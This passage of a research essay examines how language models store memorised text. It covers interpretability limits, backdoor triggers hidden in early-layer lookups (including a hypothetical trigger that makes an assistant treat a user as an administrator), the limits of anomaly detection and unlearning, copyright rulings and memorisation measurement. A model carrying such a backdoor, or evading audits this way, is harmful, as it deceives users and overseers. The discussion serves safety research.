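Leaving part of a model as a black box means failing to reverse-engineer the model completely, because the weights in that part belong to the model too. The Google DeepMind researchers counted their failure as evidence against that goal, but said it did not make them much more pessimistic about whether interpretability could help with safety. In a later review, written at the end of 2024 at the earliest, Nanda still says the project was a good idea at the time and its circuit analysis a decent case study. But he concludes, from other evidence as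 well as the athlete study, that this kind of problem is "cursed" and that researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. He also says that the project took too long and that little work has built on it.

### Special cases that rarely activate

Some lookups could matter a great deal. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase, that makes a model behave differently. It could work like the recall of a canary, with a rare run of tokens as the key and a change in behaviour, instead of a digit, as the value. Hobbhahn gave detecting backdoors as a secondary reason for studying memorisation.

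Jermyn's toy network, trained on data with a repeated example, contains both normal mechanisms and a hard-coded special case that rarely activates. Olah treats it as a stand-in for a model with one harmful feature in superposition with many harmless ones. He notes that interpretability has mostly succeeded with clean circuits that generalise, and points to evidence that more overfitted networks are harder to understand. If so, researchers' methods may work worst on the parts of a model where a trigger for harmful behaviour would be.

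Treating the early layers as a black box could hide such a trigger. For example, an assistant might be designed to show internal files only to administrators. A trigger phrase makes its early layers add the vector for "the user is an administrator", and the later layers respond correctly to it. A researcher who had mapped every later circuit would find nothing wrong with them, because the fault is in the early layers' lookup. The researcher also wouldn't think to test the phrase, since it is not the name of a known entity.

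*Fact Finding* acknowledges a milder version of this problem: without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that you have found every fact the early layers add. It suggests measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for. That is a sensible check for facts about athletes, but it would miss a trigger that occurs once in 10 billion tokens. Even if missing the trigger changed the error at that token by 10 bits, the average would change by only a billionth of a bit per token, which is far too little to notice.

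The Google DeepMind researchers said they would welcome concrete cases where interpretability is useful only if it can untangle computation in superposition. A hidden trigger is a good candidate for such a case.

### Detection without decoding

People might be able to find a trigger without decoding it. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag cases where a model produces an output for an unusual reason, even if the output looks normal. In a discussion with Olah, another researcher argued that a detector has to show that unusual features are active, but not which ones or what directions they use. One approach would be to learn an "explanation" of the model's behaviour on trusted text, then test whether it still holds for a new input. Automatic training could produce the explanation, and people might not be able to read it.

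Olah suspects that this is not much easier than interpretability as a whole, because a detector has to distinguish a special case from an unusual combination of ordinary features. The pentagon in Jermyn's network illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the memorised example points in one direction, and the two neighbouring features point 72 degrees to either side. If both features are active with strength 1, their sum points exactly towards the memorised example, with length

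$$2\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.62.$$

An input unrelated to the memorised example therefore looks like a weaker version of it. In two dimensions, a cut-off above 0.62 would exclude such inputs as long as the features never get much stronger, but a language model has thousands of dimensions and far more combinations to rule out.

Olah also argues that anyone who can tell whether a given feature is active can use that knowledge to recover the features themselves, and so has in effect solved superposition. The other researcher did not see how this would follow. The objection seems right if a detector shows only that something unusual happened, since that is much less information than Olah's argument requires, but nobody in the discussion had a working detector.

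Such a detector would need trusted text without the trigger in it, or it would learn to treat the trigger as normal. It would also flag much harmless recall. If one input in a million contains a trigger and one in a thousand prompts the model to recite something rare, even a perfect detector of special cases would raise 1,000 harmless alarms for every real one. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what each lookup does. A canary's lookup should affect only the next few digits, whereas a trigger might change how the model handles the rest of a conversation. Researchers could test this by blocking the lookup's output, even without knowing how the model stores the key.

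Removing a trigger is harder to verify. A commenter on *Fact Finding* suggested locating facts by retraining a model on one altered fact and recording which weights change. The reply was that training might leave the old fact in place and add something in another layer that cancels it out. A model trained to ignore a trigger might likewise keep the lookup and learn to suppress it. Something similar may have happened in the unlearning test by Huang and colleagues, where a small change to the prompt made the model output a 64-digit hash again.

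### Whether a model contains a copy of a text

A related problem arises in copyright law for books and songs, though presumably not for random identifiers, which have no creative content to protect. If a model's weights count legally as containing a copy of a work, making or distributing the model can infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it for the text. Companies that release their weights would be especially exposed, because every download would create another copy.

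Lemley and Cooper (2026) say in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US courts have not yet directly faced the question of whether a model contains a copy of a work. They expect courts to decide based on what the model can do, since nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular text. On their reading, a model contains a copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.

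Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first *Harry Potter* book when given a short snippet from its opening. Meta also trained the model on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but the same procedure recovered none of that book's text beyond the prompt. Lemley and Cooper would say that the model contains a copy of the *Harry Potter* book but not, as far as current methods can show, of *Sandman Slim*.

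They are less certain about text that appears only once in about 1,000 attempts. For a passage of 50 tokens, that corresponds to an average probability per token of

$$0.001^{1/50} \approx 0.87.$$

A model can strongly favour every correct token in a passage and still rarely reproduce the passage when a program samples tokens according to their probabilities. Beam search, which keeps several promising continuations and looks for the most probable one, may find the same passage every time. Lemley and Cooper lean towards calling the text a copy if such a method retrieves it reliably, and towards saying there is no copy if only repeated sampling works. This may be a workable legal rule, but it is a strange account of storage, because whether the model contains a copy can depend on the decoding method even when the weights stay the same. Lemley and Cooper also find this unsatisfying, and would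 prefer the law to focus on what models output.

European courts have reached different conclusions. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained or stored the work, and that this model had not. Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports that the judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the case going before the Court of Appeal.

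A week after the London judgment, the Regional Court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about German song lyrics. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the court held memorisation in a model's parameters to be reproduction, even if the lyrics are stored as probability values. OpenAI had argued that GEMA, the music rights society that sued it, must identify which parts of the text the model stored. The court disagreed because it was enough that the model could generate recognisable lyrics, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. The model produced them in response to simple questions such as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" OpenAI has appealed. It says its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung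 von Liedtexten* (2026).

The Munich court took the same approach on 31 July 2026 in a case against the AI music company Suno. According to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*, it found that storing a work counts as copying it if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve the whole work. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original. Suno must pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*) but plans to appeal (*GEMA v. Suno*).

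The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between the Suno and Getty rulings. Lemley and Cooper note that the OpenAI and Getty cases involved different models, kinds of content and evidence. Courts in London and Munich could therefore apply a functional test and reach different results without inconsistency. But they would have to apply it to each work separately, since Stable Diffusion does reproduce some of its training images.

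A court can use these tests to decide whether a model contains a copy without knowing how the model stores it. How it is stored matters more for remedies. Some plaintiffs have asked courts to order the destruction of models. Removing only the disputed work would be less drastic, but Lemley and Cooper think complete removal would be very difficult, perhaps impossible. How much removal would damage other memorised text depends on whether each passage has its own direction or shares its weights with others.

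Liability for a model's outputs can be argued without deciding what its weights contain. For example, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Measuring and preventing recall

Developers can also measure leakage without understanding the mechanism. One method, counterfactual memorisation, compares models that trained on a text $x$ with models that did not:

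$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[L(x) \mid x \text{ left out}] - \mathbb{E}[L(x) \mid x \text{ included}],$$

where $L(x)$ is a model's error on the text. The score depends only on these errors, not on whether the model uses a readable feature or an unreadable table.

Duplicates complicate the measurement. If 1,000 files contain the same identifier, leaving out one of them changes almost nothing, and the score would wrongly indicate that the model had not memorised it. The solution is to leave out every file that contains the string, which is easy for an exact identifier but harder for a quotation with many variants. As the rule for what to leave out broadens from near-copies to everything on the same subject, the comparison gradually shifts from measuring memorisation to measuring generalisation.

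Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data before training, which doesn't require interpreting any weights. They can also filter a trained model's outputs so that users don't see memorised text, although this leaves the text in the model.

These methods can't prove that a string is absent. Lemley and Cooper point out that new extraction techniques keep revealing text that earlier ones missed. A developer who wants to show that a finished model no longer contains a leaked password would need some way to check the weights directly, and that check would depend on how models store random strings.
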